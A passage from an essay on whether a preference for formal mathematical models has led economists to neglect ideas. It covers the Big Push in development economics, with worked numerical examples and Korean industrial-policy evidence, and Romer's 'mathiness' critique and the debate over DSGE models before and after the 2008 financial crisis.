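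Krugman compares the episode to the history of European maps of Africa, which he knows from a friend's paper. Fifteenth-century mapmakers got the coastline badly wrong but filled the interior with detail from second-hand and third-hand reports, including real places such as Timbuktu and the River Niger and a mythical people with their mouths in their stomachs. As standards rose, mapmakers accepted only what reliable travellers had measured with sextant and compass. By the 18th century the coast was accurate and the interior was nearly blank. Explorers had filled it in correctly by the end of the 19th century, but for a long time better technique had left Europeans knowing less about the interior than before.

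The harm Krugman describes came from habit. People who work with a map that is blank in the middle start to imagine that the place itself is empty, and researchers can similarly come to treat an effect they haven't studied as zero.

### The Big Push in numbers

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) formalised the idea in *Industrialization and the Big Push*. Krugman's simplified version needs only arithmetic. The numbers here are illustrative.

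Suppose that a country has 10 workers for each good that people buy. With traditional methods one worker makes one unit, so the economy produces 10 units of each good. Both the price of a unit and the traditional wage are 1. For each good there is one entrepreneur who could build a modern factory. To produce *Q* units she would need this many workers:

$$L = F + cQ = 2 + 0.5\,Q$$

The 2 is the fixed labour she needs however little she makes, and it creates the economies of scale. She has to pay a wage *w* above 1 to attract workers from traditional jobs, but she can't charge more than 1 for her product because traditional producers would undercut her. With this assumption, Murphy and his colleagues avoid the problem that had defeated earlier economists. They don't need a theory of how large rivals would set the price, because the traditional producers set it.

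If one entrepreneur modernises alone, her customers are no richer than before, and she sells 10 units. She needs 2 + 5 = 7 workers, so she takes in 10 and pays out 7*w*. She makes a profit only if *w* is below 10/7, or about 1.43.

If all the entrepreneurs modernise, each employs 10 workers and makes (10 − 2)/0.5 = 16 units. People can afford to buy them, because all the factories' revenue goes to somebody as wages or profit. Each entrepreneur takes in 16 and pays 10*w* in wages, so she makes a profit if *w* is below 1.6.

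Suppose the modern wage is 1.5. An entrepreneur who opens a factory first takes in 10, pays out 10.5 and loses 0.5. If all the entrepreneurs open factories together, each takes in 16, pays out 15 and gains 1. The same country, with the same workers and technology, can therefore stay at 10 units of each good or reach 16, depending on what each entrepreneur expects the others to do. With a wage below 1.43, the country industrialises without help, and with a wage above 1.6, factories lose money even if they all open at once.

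The size of the trap depends on the amount of fixed labour. The other numbers in this table are unchanged.

| Fixed labour per factory | Highest wage at which a lone factory breaks even | Highest wage at which all factories break even together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With no fixed labour, the two wages are the same and there is no trap, so the idea depends on economies of scale. With 5 fixed workers, a factory's overhead uses up all the labour it saves, so modern methods produce no more than traditional ones. A trap is possible between these extremes, but only within a fairly narrow range of wages.

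Murphy and colleagues also found that economies of scale aren't enough for a Big Push to work. Suppose factories pay the traditional wage of 1 and need 6 fixed workers. A lone factory uses 11 workers to make 10 units and loses 1. If all the entrepreneurs modernise, each uses 10 workers to make 8 units and loses 2, so the push increases the losses. If a factory affects other firms only through its owners' profits, its losses make the country poorer and shrink everyone's market. A higher factory wage changes this, because a factory can then lose money and still leave its workers with more to spend. Murphy and colleagues concluded that the conditions for a Big Push are stricter than the writers of the 1940s and 1950s had loosely suggested.

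They also modelled two other ways in which a push could work. In one, firms pay for their factories now and earn the income later, so even an unprofitable factory adds to the future demand that other firms rely on. In the other, many industries share a railway that is worth building only if enough of them use it. In the version with delayed income, if firms build their factories when labour is especially valuable elsewhere, the country can have two possible outcomes and be less efficient in the industrialised one. The older writers had assumed that industrialising would leave people better off.

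### What the model added

Krugman concludes from the episode that the preference for models blinded economists to a sensible idea for a generation. He puts it most bluntly in an autobiographical essay, *How I Work*: "We just don't see what we can't formalize." But he also thinks that only a model could show what the idea amounted to.

Before 1989, he reports, economists tended to regard the Big Push as nonsense, because rational firms would adopt a better technology if one existed. Other people tended to assume that a poverty trap must come from a complicated mixture of short-sighted investors, cultural barriers and poor information. The model shows that both groups were mistaken, since the trap can arise among rational, fully informed entrepreneurs with no cultural barriers. It also shows that the trap need not arise. In the model, the story of the shoe factory holds for a wage of 1.5 but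 not for 1.4 or 1.7, although it sounds as if it must be true when told in words. An economist therefore has to measure wages and costs before recommending anything.

Krugman defends the model's silliness with an example from meteorology. Dave Fultz of the University of Chicago put a dish-pan of water on a slowly rotating turntable and heated the pan around the rim. The pan had no oceans or mountains, but the water formed something like trade winds, storms and a jet stream, which suggested that heat and rotation account for the basic pattern of the weather.

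Krugman also suggests that a temporary loss of knowledge may be an unavoidable price of progress. His own description of the model makes this hard to accept. The model takes three pages, two equations and one diagram, and he says it could apparently have been written as easily in 1955 as in 1989. If so, the mathematics was not the obstacle. In his Nobel lecture, *The Increasing Returns Revolution in Trade and Geography* (2008), Krugman instead describes a change of attitude. Many trade theorists of the late 1970s wanted to prove general theorems, and some dismissed models built on deliberately unrealistic special cases as pointless or as cheating. Economists could perhaps have modelled the Big Push much earlier if they had accepted such a simple special case as serious work. The fault would then lie partly in a narrow view of what a good model looks like, as well as in the preference for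 models over words.

### Was the mathematics really to blame?

Joseph Stiglitz, who later shared the Nobel memorial prize with Akerlof, rejected much of this history when Krugman presented an earlier version at a World Bank conference in 1992. In his published reply, *Comment on "Toward a Counter-Counterrevolution in Development Theory," by Krugman* (1993), Stiglitz says that the theory "never died". Economists at Cambridge, Oxford and Stanford went on working on economies of scale and imperfect competition, even if their colleagues at MIT took little notice. Formal models existed too. He lists work from the 1960s by Kenneth Arrow, Hirofumi Uzawa, Ken-Ichi Inada, and Nicholas Kaldor with James Mirrlees, most of it on how growth arises from within an economy. (Paul Romer's later dispute with his colleagues about mathiness concerned models of this kind.)

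These examples count against any claim that economists had no formal models of growth along these lines. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about the Big Push, because Stiglitz doesn't name an earlier model of Rosenstein-Rodan's argument, and he agrees that the theory of imperfect competition developed in the 1970s was crucial. He also admits that he and others were dissatisfied with the early models because changing a special assumption altered the results too much. He wonders how much of the later progress came from lower standards, with economists more willing to accept such assumptions. Krugman welcomes the same change of attitude, which Stiglitz describes less favourably.

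Stiglitz thinks politics explains the decline better. Free-market ideas became dominant in Britain and the United States, and economists there had little interest in a theory that called for government coordination, whether or not it had been modelled. He doubts that a formal model in 1943 would have made the theory more palatable. He also thinks Lewis's surplus-labour model succeeded because it described something important, the movement of workers from farms to more productive jobs in cities, and not because it was easy to formalise.

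The history of trade theory is some help in choosing between the two explanations. In 1966 Bela Balassa explained why similar countries sell each other similar goods, such as cars. Each country specialises in part of the range, and longer production runs lower its costs. Yet according to Krugman, this explanation was not part of standard trade theory around 1975, and it seemed incomprehensible rather than wrong until economists had models of imperfect competition. Economies of scale usually strengthen the case for free trade, so a liking for free markets can't explain why trade theorists ignored them. This supports Krugman's view that a preference for formal models can by itself lead a field to neglect an idea, though he is describing the neglect that preceded his own success. Both causes may have operated in development economics, because the models economists could handle also suited the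 politics of the time.

According to Krugman, Hirschman's answer was that theorists and policymakers could and should ignore the pressure for mathematically consistent analysis and tackle development pragmatically. Hirschman was capable of the mathematics and had contributed to the formal theory of devaluation in the 1940s. The case for his position is that building a model loses knowledge as well as gaining it, and someone who understands a country deeply may reasonably judge that the loss is larger. Krugman respects this but replies that writers who avoid models rely on metaphors, which are also simplified models, with hidden assumptions. He adds that economists soon forget ideas that nobody has put into a form they can teach. Even if they do, that is no evidence that Hirschman was wrong about development. Krugman also says that he knows little of Hirschman's work beyond the one book, so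 his account may not represent the position fairly.

Rémy Herrera, a left-wing French economist, sees the rescue of development economics as a loss. In *The Neoliberal 'Rebirth' of Development Economics*, he agrees that the field fell out of favour partly because it lacked mathematics. But the field had begun by rejecting the doctrine that markets and trade reliably benefit poor countries, and it drew in Marxists, planners and writers from Latin America, Asia and Africa who studied power between rich and poor countries. Herrera argues that mainstream economists absorbed the field by explaining everything through individuals who maximise their own gains, and discarded the rest. The Big Push model partly supports him, since it leaves out foreign lenders, colonial history and political conflict, and recovers only one argument from a large and varied literature. This doesn't settle whether the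 rest was worth recovering, and Herrera spends more effort on the political uses of mainstream theory than on showing that the discarded claims were true.

### A steel mill in South Korea

The neglect of the Big Push seems to have affected policy as well as academic research. Krugman says the view of the economy as perfectly competitive and without economies of scale spread from development economics to the World Bank and other institutions, and eventually shaped much actual policy. However, he isn't sure policy would have been much better otherwise, because good economic analysis influences successful policy less than economists like to think. Governments could also get the idea from other sources. Stiglitz cites a British employment tax based on Kaldor's theories, and he believes such theories were part of the background to industrial policy in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

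South Korea is the clearest test. In 1969 the World Bank and the US Export-Import Bank blocked its plan to build a large steel mill. The World Bank concluded that Korea "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel", meaning that steel was not among the things Korea could make relatively cheaply. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025) quotes this judgment and studies what happened next. From 1973 the government of Park Chung-hee directed cheap credit and tax breaks to steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Its motive was largely military, since it feared that American troops would leave. The programme effectively ended when Park was assassinated in 1979.

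Economists had long been sceptical of Korea's industrial policy. Earlier studies found that the industries Korea protected had lower productivity, or that the targeted industries had few links to the rest of the economy. Critics also blamed the programme for wasted credit and idle capacity. Most of the quantitative studies were correlational, however, and a government may choose to support industries that are already weak. Lane used yearly data on Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986 to compare the change in targeted industries after 1973 with the change in the others. Relative to the rest, the targeted industries expanded their output by more than 100%, and their labour productivity rose by more than 15%. Their exports continued to improve relative to those of other industries after the subsidies ended.

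This comparison assumes that the two groups of industries would otherwise have developed in parallel. Korean planners picked industries in which they saw potential, partly by studying Japan, so the targeted ones might have grown faster anyway. Lane tried to deal with this by checking how the industries developed before 1973 and comparing them with the same industries in other countries.

The World Bank may have been right about Korea's costs in 1969 and still have given poor advice. In a model without economies of scale or learning, a country's present advantages are a good guide to its future ones. Korean planners replied that investment could create an advantage, and the results fit their view better. But this doesn't show that the programme was worth its cost, because Lane says he measured neither the costs nor the effect on the economy as a whole. There is also no direct evidence that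 the World Bank refused because of a formal model. Lenders had plenty of other reasons to be nervous about a poor and politically unstable country.

### Is the Big Push true?

An industrial policy can succeed without being a Big Push. Rosenstein-Rodan's argument was about factory workers buying one another's products. Korea promoted a few heavy industries, which is closer to what Hirschman recommended. Lane found benefits to the industries that bought from the targeted ones, a forward linkage, but little benefit to the targeted industries' suppliers. This may be because the government had chosen industries near the start of the production chain, such as steel, which have fewer suppliers.

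International trade is another problem for the original argument. With a modern wage of 1.5, an entrepreneur in the example breaks even once she sells 12 units. She can sell only 10 at home, but if she can export another 2 at the same price, she no longer needs anyone else to modernise. Stiglitz made this objection in general terms, and Murphy and colleagues had anticipated it. They cited figures showing that domestic demand growth accounted for 72–74% of industrial output growth in fast-growing countries with more than 20 million people, and for 53% even in Korea between 1955 and 1973. But these figures don't show whether firms could have sold more abroad if they had needed to. The version with the shared railway avoids the problem, since exporters need railways too.

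The most direct test is Choi and Shim (2026), *Industrialization and the Big Push*, which takes its title from the 1989 paper. Choi and Shim studied South Korea's temporary subsidies in the 1970s for adopting modern foreign technology. Firms that adopted it performed better, nearby firms benefited, and a firm was more likely to adopt if others in its area already had. This is what one would expect if firms were waiting for one another. Choi and Shim then built these estimates into a model in which an economy can have more than one stable state, depending on the parameter values. In an earlier version, Choi and Shim (2024) report that the subsidies moved Korea to a more industrialised state in the model.

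The evidence for local spillovers comes from data on firms, but the claim that Korea moved from one stable state to another comes from the model, because nobody can observe Korea without the subsidies. In *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy* (2021), Choi and Levchenko found that firms subsidised during the heavy-industry programme were still larger than unsubsidised firms 30 years later. This is consistent with a lasting shift, but a firm can stay large without making the country richer. On VoxDev, a website about development research, Choi, Levchenko and colleagues note that economists have lacked the long-run data on individual firms needed to tell whether the dominance of large companies helped or hurt growth in countries like Korea.

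The Korean studies therefore support the idea that firms can depend on one another to grow, but they find that this happens mainly through shared technology and cheaper inputs rather than through workers' wages. They also suggest that the 1989 model still omits something important. Lane suspects that industrial policy succeeds only where officials are competent and politicians have reason to let them work, and the model includes neither condition.

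Many other attempts at a Big Push have failed, and economists don't learn much about these failures by studying Korea. *Contagious disruptions and complexity traps in economic development* (2017) offers one possible reason for them, using another formal model. Modern production depends on long supply chains, so a failure in one firm can spread to the firms that rely on it. The 1989 model leaves this out because it assumes that every factory that opens works. If all firms adopt overly complex technology at the same time, without enough protection against these disruptions, the economy can end up poorer than it started.

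## Macroeconomics: "mathiness" and the 2008 financial crisis

Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel memorial prize for his work on economic growth, is an unlikely critic of mathematics in economics. He recommends Krugman's history of development economics for its account of the drawbacks and benefits of mathematical theory. But in 2015 he accused several of the most eminent economists in his own field of using equations to cover for weak arguments, and in 2016 he attacked the models that economists use to explain recessions. The 2015 criticism concerns how economists write and judge theory. The 2016 criticism bears more directly on whether they reached false conclusions, because the most widely used of those models left out banking crises.

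### Words tied to symbols

Romer (2015), in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, starts with theory he admires. In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, the word "capital" stands for one variable in the equations, which corresponds to a figure in the national accounts and to physical machines and buildings. In 1962 Gary Becker gave "human capital" the same kind of precise meaning. A reader can check what Solow and Becker wrote against their equations, and then check the equations against data.

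Mathiness also mixes words and symbols, but the links between them are loose, so an author can move from one claim to another without the reader noticing. One of Romer's examples is a 2010 paper by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott, which adds "location" to the usual inputs to production. Location has no unit of measurement and can't be observed. They assume that a country's supply of it is proportional to its population. Romer asks whether a 70-year-old retiree then adds as much location as a 5-year-old, and how either of them raises output.

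Romer examines the wording in a blog post, *Ed Prescott is No Robert Solow, No Gary Becker*. McGrattan and Prescott illustrate "technology capital" with brands, where Wal-Mart is unit 1 and Home Depot is unit 2. On Romer's reading of their equations, a firm needs one unit for each location, and the United States has as many locations as people, so Wal-Mart must be using more than 300 million units. This reading may be unfair, because he also quotes an earlier definition of theirs that lets a firm use the same technology capital in many places at once, so one unit might be enough for Wal-Mart. But if a specialist who had discussed the earlier paper with its authors could not tell which reading was right, that supports Romer's complaint about the wording.

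### Growth of 2%, eventually

Romer's most mathematical example is a 2014 paper by Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll, in which growth comes from knowledge spreading between people. He reconstructs its argument as follows.

1. Lucas and Moll first assume, in effect, that there is no upper limit to what somebody already knows at the start. Growth then settles at a steady rate, 2% a year in Romer's calculations.
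2. This assumption is hard to justify. They therefore offer an alternative, in which knowledge starts out limited but new knowledge arrives at a rate β, which can be as low as one likes. They call the two versions "observationally equivalent".
3. For any β above zero, growth in the second version also reaches 2% in the end.
4. But nobody observes the end. At any actual date, growth in the second version gets closer to zero as β gets smaller.

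A toy formula has the same property, although it is not the one in the paper:

$$g_\beta(t) = 2\% \times \left(1 - e^{-\beta t}\right)$$

| Arrival rate β | Growth in year 50 | Growth in year 300 | Growth in year 3,000 | Limit as time goes to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 1.90% | 2.00% | 2% |
| 0.001 | 0.10% | 0.52% | 1.90% | 2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.52% | 2% |

The growth rate is 2% for every β if time goes to infinity first, but zero at every date if β goes to zero first. The two limits therefore can't be swapped, and neither answer holds in general. Lucas and Moll wrote that the frequency of innovation "does not affect the growth rate", which is true of the last column but false of any growth rate that a statistician could measure. In the online appendix to his paper, Romer plots growth in their second version and finds that growth in year 300 falls from almost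 2% to almost zero as β gets smaller. He says that he and others told Lucas and Moll about the problem before publication, but that they kept the passage and the *Journal of Political Economy* printed it.

This objection can be disputed. Nobody is free to choose β, which is supposed to describe how often ideas actually arrive. It makes sense to look at the economy long after ideas began arriving, when growth is 2% in either version. Taking β to zero first describes a world in which nobody ever discovers anything, and it would be odd to judge a growth model by that case. This argument defends the model well, but it is a weaker defence of the phrase "observationally equivalent", because Lucas and Moll themselves invoked an "arbitrarily low frequency". If the frequency is low enough, the wait for 2% growth is longer than recorded history.

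### A fault of style

Romer objected to a style in which economists draw conclusions that don't follow from their assumptions. Many readers thought he was joining an old complaint about too much mathematics, so he replied in *Mathiness and Academic Identity* with a short true-or-false test on his own views. He marked every statement false, including that economists should use less mathematics, that a mathematical error is an example of mathiness, and that abstract models which may turn out to be useless are examples of it. One of Lucas's models assumes that every bit of knowledge anyone will ever have is already known to somebody alive today, and Romer thought this was reasonable to investigate.

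Mathiness is therefore quite different from the bias in favour of formal models that other critics describe. Someone who writes a mathy paper gets the prestige of a model without the discipline, and the cure is a more careful model. Romer does blame the way economists judge one another's work, though. He found a slip in a proof in Lucas's 2009 paper, of a kind he says anyone could make, and was struck that no colleague, referee or editor had caught it. He fears a "market for lemons", an idea that comes from Akerlof's famous paper on used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay for quality, so the good cars disappear. Readers who have wasted too much time on mathy papers will similarly stop checking anybody's equations, and then authors have no reason to make them sound. (Unlike most of the people whom Eriksson's meaningless equation impressed, these readers have the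 training to check and have stopped bothering.)

Romer's only evidence that this has happened to growth theory as a whole is a few papers that he picked himself. Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics*, a collection of economists' reactions, includes Joshua Gans's view that anecdotes don't establish a pervasive problem and that somebody should test the claim. Noah Smith, however, wrote in *Paul Romer on mathiness* (2015) that all of macroeconomic theory is full of mathiness, including most of its best models, and that Solow's is a rare exception. Romer proposed a sensible test of whether the word "location" refers to anything. He offered to bet $10,000 that it would never lead to a change in the official American statistics, whereas work building on Solow's model had led to one.

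### Was Romer defending his own model?

The papers that Romer attacks all assume price-taking, which means that every firm accepts the market price as given. Romer had given up this assumption in his own work. An idea, such as the design of a mobile phone, is "nonrival", meaning that any number of people can use it at once. He argues that if all firms are price-takers, their revenue only just covers ordinary inputs such as labour and machines, leaving nothing to pay for the design. Firms would then have no reason to invent one, and discoveries would have to happen by accident. He prefers models of monopolistic competition, in which an inventor can charge more than the cost of production.

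David Andolfatto, a macroeconomist who had published on growth, suspected that Romer was frustrated because his ideas had not displaced competing ones. Andolfatto says that he and Glenn MacDonald assumed price-taking in their own model for convenience, not out of respect for a dogma. He also says that firms in this model can partly keep others from using their ideas, which Romer had claimed was impossible under price-taking. If so, Romer's verbal claim went further than the mathematics supported.

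Andolfatto thinks much of the quarrel is about wording. Lucas had written that economists know how to put knowledge "embodied" in books and machines into a growth model, but also know that this "does not by itself provide an engine of sustained growth". Romer calls this false, because in some models a growing variety of machines does sustain growth. Brad DeLong, in Equitable Growth's *Over at Project Syndicate*, says Lucas's claim is true only if the return on that kind of capital eventually falls to zero as capital accumulates. Andolfatto suggests that Lucas could have avoided the quarrel by writing "not necessarily". But the missing word is worth arguing about, because economists build models to find out whether something holds always or only under a certain condition.

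Romer's idea of good theory has also been criticized. He cites Joan Robinson's campaign in the 1950s against Solow's kind of theory as an example of academic politics. Econlib's *Did Paul Romer Just Call for a Witch Hunt* replies that Robinson was right on the substance, which was whether economists can add up a country's capital into a single measurable quantity. If they can't, the word "capital", which Romer praises for its close link to the data, is less closely linked than he thinks.

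In *My Paper "Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth"*, Romer argues that science produces consensus, so persistent disagreement is a sign that some participants aren't committed to scientific norms. He sees the 20-year stalemate between the two camps in growth theory as an example. The political economist Matthew Watson (2015) disagrees, pointing out that people want different things from economic institutions, so economics may have to remain plural for as long as politics does. This is a reasonable point about what governments should do, but it doesn't help much with a question like how fast the Lucas–Moll economy is growing in year 300.

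Romer concedes that problems in growth theory may do little direct harm, because governments rarely change the policies that affect long-run growth. He suggests that economists look next at theories of recessions, where the stakes are higher.

### The model that central banks used in 2007

According to Gali (2018), the New Keynesian model dominated macroeconomics when the first signs of the financial crisis appeared in August 2007. Universities all over the world taught it, and central banks had put it at the core of their larger models. The New Keynesian model is a type of dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. It describes a whole economy over time, with random shocks, and requires the decisions of households and firms to be consistent with one another.

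The New Keynesian model grew out of the real business cycle model that Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published in 1982. In that model, all markets are perfectly competitive, and recessions are the economy's efficient response to changes in technology. A government that tries to smooth them out makes people worse off, and money has no effect on output. *On DSGE Models* (Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt, 2018), the best-known defence of this kind of modelling, says that enthusiasm for the 1982 model crumbled because it fitted badly with data on individual households and hours worked, and with the severe recession that followed when Paul Volcker's Federal Reserve fought inflation after 1979.

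New Keynesians kept most of the older model but made prices and wages sticky. In the standard version, a random set of firms can change their prices each quarter. If one firm in four can do so, about 32% still charge the old price a year later (0.75⁴). Prices therefore rise only slowly when the central bank unexpectedly cuts interest rates, and borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms. The single household that represents all consumers brings some of its spending forward. Firms hire more people to meet the demand, wages rise, and in time so do prices.

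The household has rational expectations, meaning it understands how the economy works and makes no systematic mistakes about the future. It also never reaches a borrowing limit. Christiano and colleagues describe how modellers added features to match the data. For example, actual consumption responds gradually to a rate cut, so in the model the household forms habits and doesn't like to change its spending quickly.

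### One household and no creditors

An economy with a single household can't have a debt crisis. If half the people in a country owe money to the other half, these debts cancel out across the whole population, so a household that represents everybody owes nothing and cannot default.

Now suppose that the lenders get nervous and demand that borrowers repay 10 units sooner than planned. The borrowers have no savings, so they cut their spending by 9. The lenders are comfortable and spend only 1 more. Total spending falls by 8, and some people lose their jobs. In the model with one household, the 10 units move from one pocket to the other and spending doesn't change at all. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

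Solow (2010), in his *Prepared Statement* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, said that such models failed the "smell test". Using one immortal planner to stand for the whole population, he said, leaves out conflicts of interest, incompatible expectations and deceptions. He also objected that modellers can explain unemployment only as voluntary. If the economy is already doing the best it can, public policy can only make things worse, so economists had built that conclusion into the assumptions. This last point fits the 1982 model better than the New Keynesian one, in which sticky prices give the central bank a useful role. Solow acknowledged that modellers had added such imperfections but thought the basic story remained the same.

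### Did tractability decide what economists left out?

Critics often say that economists built models with one household and no banks because the mathematics was easier. It was easier, because when households differ, interest rates depend on how wealth is spread among them, and each household has to forecast how that spread will change. Solow, however, did not make this argument. He called it an interesting question why macroeconomists had led themselves "down this particular garden path" and left it open.

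Christiano and colleagues, who defend the models, give the clearest admission that tractability mattered. They say that the price lottery conflicts with some of the data on how individual firms set prices, but that modellers keep it because it captures "in an elegant and tractable manner" how firms respond to changes in demand mainly by changing how much they produce. They add that it is a good approximation to more plausible models when inflation is moderate. This is a sensible reason to keep a false assumption, and it makes clear when to trust the assumption. Nobody appears to have given a similar justification for leaving out bank failures before 2008.

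Romer (2016), in *The Trouble with Macroeconomics*, blames deference more than tractability. He argues that a few brilliant people earn respect for real advances in mathematical modelling, others follow the directions they recommend, and eventually facts that contradict the leaders' theory stop mattering. His main example is the Volcker episode, when the Federal Reserve raised the real interest rate from about zero to 5% and unemployment reached 10.8% in the second of the two recessions that followed. Yet Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters, whose model became a standard for central banks, found that monetary policy shocks explained only a small fraction of the movements in output and inflation. The model attributed most of these movements to forces that Romer finds so mysterious that he renames them after trolls, gremlins and phlogiston (a substance that chemists once believed was released by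 burning).

He exaggerates here. In such a model, a "shock" is a departure from the central bank's usual behaviour. Shocks can be small even when that usual behaviour has large effects. Christiano and colleagues also insist that monetary policy matters in the short run in New Keynesian models.

Romer's statistical objection is harder to answer. The Smets–Wouters model has 7 main variables. If each can affect all the others, there are 49 unknown numbers to estimate: 42 effects and 7 constants. The averages in the data provide 7 equations, so the modeller has to get the other 42 numbers from somewhere else. If people's expectations of each variable matter too, there are 98 unknowns, and 91 have to come from elsewhere. Modellers supply them partly through theory and partly by telling the software in advance which values are plausible. Romer complains that they then bury these choices so deep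 in the mathematics that a referee can't find them and is too embarrassed to ask.

Christiano and colleagues agree that data on the whole economy can't distinguish between many rival models, so they propose using data on individual firms and households. They also think DSGE models are more open to criticism than the alternatives, because the assumptions are written down. An economist who combines several small models in her head has to weigh them against one another by judgment, which nobody else can inspect. Romer and his opponents both want models that are open to criticism, but they disagree about whether DSGE models are.

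Stiglitz, who had blamed politics for the decline of development economics, also criticised DSGE models. He argued that they rested on the wrong account of individual behaviour and that their treatment of finance was too poor for predicting or responding to a crisis. Christiano and colleagues wrote their defence of the models partly in response to him.

### The models already on the shelf

V. V. Chari of the University of Minnesota testified at the same hearing as Solow and called the critics' factual claims wrong. In *Testimony before the Committee on Science and Technology*, Chari (2010) pointed out that Ben Bernanke, by then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had built his academic career on putting financial frictions into macroeconomic models. Financial frictions are obstacles between lenders and borrowers. In the mechanism that Bernanke and Mark Gertler described in 1989, a firm with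 a lot of its own money at stake can borrow cheaply because its lenders face less risk. A slump reduces the firm's wealth, which makes borrowing more expensive, so the firm invests less and the slump gets deeper.

Chari also cited well-known models by Rao Aiyagari, Per Krusell and Tony Smith that had many different households, and work from the late 1970s in which John Kareken and Neil Wallace showed that banks take excessive risks if their creditors expect the government to rescue them. He reported that about 50 of the 440 papers at a recent conference dealt with macroeconomic policy, and that doing nothing was not the government's best policy in any of them.

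So economists had been able to model each of the missing elements for years, which is a serious problem for the claim that tractability kept them out. Combining them was harder. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Modern macroeconomic models as tools for economic policy* (2010), its president, Narayana Kocherlakota, wrote that few if any models yet treated frictions in finance, prices and the labour market together, and that those with financial frictions still dealt with banks crudely. Tractability may therefore explain why the *standard* model had no banks, but it can't explain why economists paid so little attention to the special models that did include financial trouble.

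Chari gave three reasons for that neglect. Modellers had fitted their models to the United States since 1945, where financial crises had been mild. Many economists also doubted that investors were shrewd enough to count on a government rescue, so they played down the theory that assumed investors would. Finally, macroeconomics had too little funding, though Chari admitted that this might sound like special pleading. The first two reasons have little to do with mathematical convenience. The second even runs against the usual criticism that economists assume people are too rational, since assuming more rationality would have helped them see the danger.

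But Chari's testimony also contains the best evidence for the critics. He approvingly quoted a saying that anyone with an interesting and coherent story can tell it in a DSGE model, and that "If you cannot, your story is incoherent." Krugman's imagined referee told Rosenstein-Rodan the same thing about economies of scale. Both judge whether an idea makes sense by whether current techniques can model it. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt went nearly as far in a 2017 draft, calling DSGE models "the only place that we can do experiments". In the 2018 version, they call such models the leading tool and grant that studying historical episodes is certainly useful.

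According to *Core models in macroeconomics*, economists never developed the models they needed in the crisis because they concentrated on one kind. It cites Simon Wren-Lewis, who believes that if the profession had been less insistent on deriving everything from individual choices, economists would have developed looser statistical models that included financial frictions. He may be right, but the claim is counterfactual. Chari's list also shows that people modelled such frictions despite that insistence.

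### Failing to predict a crisis and failing to consider one

Christiano and colleagues admit that DSGE modellers failed to predict the crisis, but add that most other economists and policymakers failed too. If economists who used other methods did no better, the models were probably not the main reason for the failure.

Economists can also be forgiven for not predicting the date of the crisis. If everyone knew that a bank would collapse on Friday, its depositors would withdraw their money on Thursday. Seismologists can't predict the day of an earthquake either, but they can tell a city that it lies on a fault. Chari makes a similar distinction when he describes the failure "more precisely" as a failure to emphasise the risks to which the economy was exposed. An economist whose only model leaves out default can't give such a warning, whatever data she uses.

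Lucas's statements show how an omission can turn into a belief. In 2003 he announced that the "central problem of depression prevention has been solved", as the World Economics Association's *Economic Depression* recalls. In the same lecture he calculated that making monetary policy more predictable would be worth only hundredths of a percent of consumption. John Cochrane had already argued in 1994 that if the gain from fine-tuning is tiny, economists "may simply be asking the wrong question", and should study deposit insurance and the central bank's role as lender of last resort to banks in a panic.

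Romer reports that Lucas conceded the point in 2013. Lucas said he had meant only that monetary trouble had not been a major source of instability in the postwar United States. He had never thought it was incapable of being one, and he now saw the months after the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008 much as he saw the early 1930s. On this account, his calculation was fine for the period it covered, but he was mistaken to draw a general conclusion from it, like an economist who measures one effect of a policy at +2 and reports that as the total effect.

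The models also made economists more confident than their evidence allowed. In 2003 Lucas endorsed Prescott's estimate that changes in technology caused 84% of the variation in output. Cochrane had found that the estimate was about 1.2 times its standard error. That implies a standard error of about 70 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval included everything from 0% to 100%.

Forecasts from before the crisis reveal little about the models' quality. Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak, in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (2010), tested a model of the Smets–Wouters type and found that it forecast inflation and growth very poorly. Statistical forecasts and the judgment of the Federal Reserve's staff were just as poor. They point out that if a central bank keeps inflation steady, the small movements that remain should be unpredictable, so good and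 bad models alike may fail to forecast them. The calm years that made the model look adequate were therefore a weak test of it. Friedman's rule of judging a model by its predictions could not have revealed in time that this one left out banks.

*Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models* (2015), by Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Frank Schorfheide, gives a better idea of how much the omission mattered. It took a model with financial frictions that economists could have used before the crisis and fitted it to data up to the third quarter of 2008. The model did not predict the panic, but once the jump in financial stress in the fourth quarter was added, it predicted a sharp fall in output and a modest, drawn-out fall in inflation, which is roughly what happened. A central bank using this model would still have been surprised by the collapse of Lehman Brothers, but it would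 have had a better idea of what was coming next. However, the paper was written years later, when economists already knew what the earlier models were missing.

### Banks and unequal households after 2008

After the crisis, economists gave banks and debt a much more central role in their models. Mark Gertler and Nobuhiro Kiyotaki, in a handbook chapter published in 2010, applied the idea of financial frictions to banks themselves. In their model, depositors will lend a bank only a certain multiple of its own capital, because they fear that its managers could misuse the money. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and capital of 10, and its depositors tolerate assets of ten times its capital. If the assets lose 5% of their value, the bank is left with assets of 95 and capital of 5. It can now hold assets of only 50, so it must sell 45. If many banks sell at once, prices fall further and more banks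 get into trouble. Economists can use such a model to study what happens if the central bank lends directly to firms, a question they were debating in 2009 and could not pose in a model without banks.

Other economists replaced the single household. Greg Kaplan, Gianluca Violante and Benjamin Moll (whose earlier paper Romer had criticised) wrote *Monetary Policy According to HANK* ("heterogeneous agent New Keynesian"). Their households differ in income and in how much of their wealth they can get at quickly. Many have little cash in reserve, as in real data, so they spend most of any extra income soon after they receive it and hardly react to interest rates.

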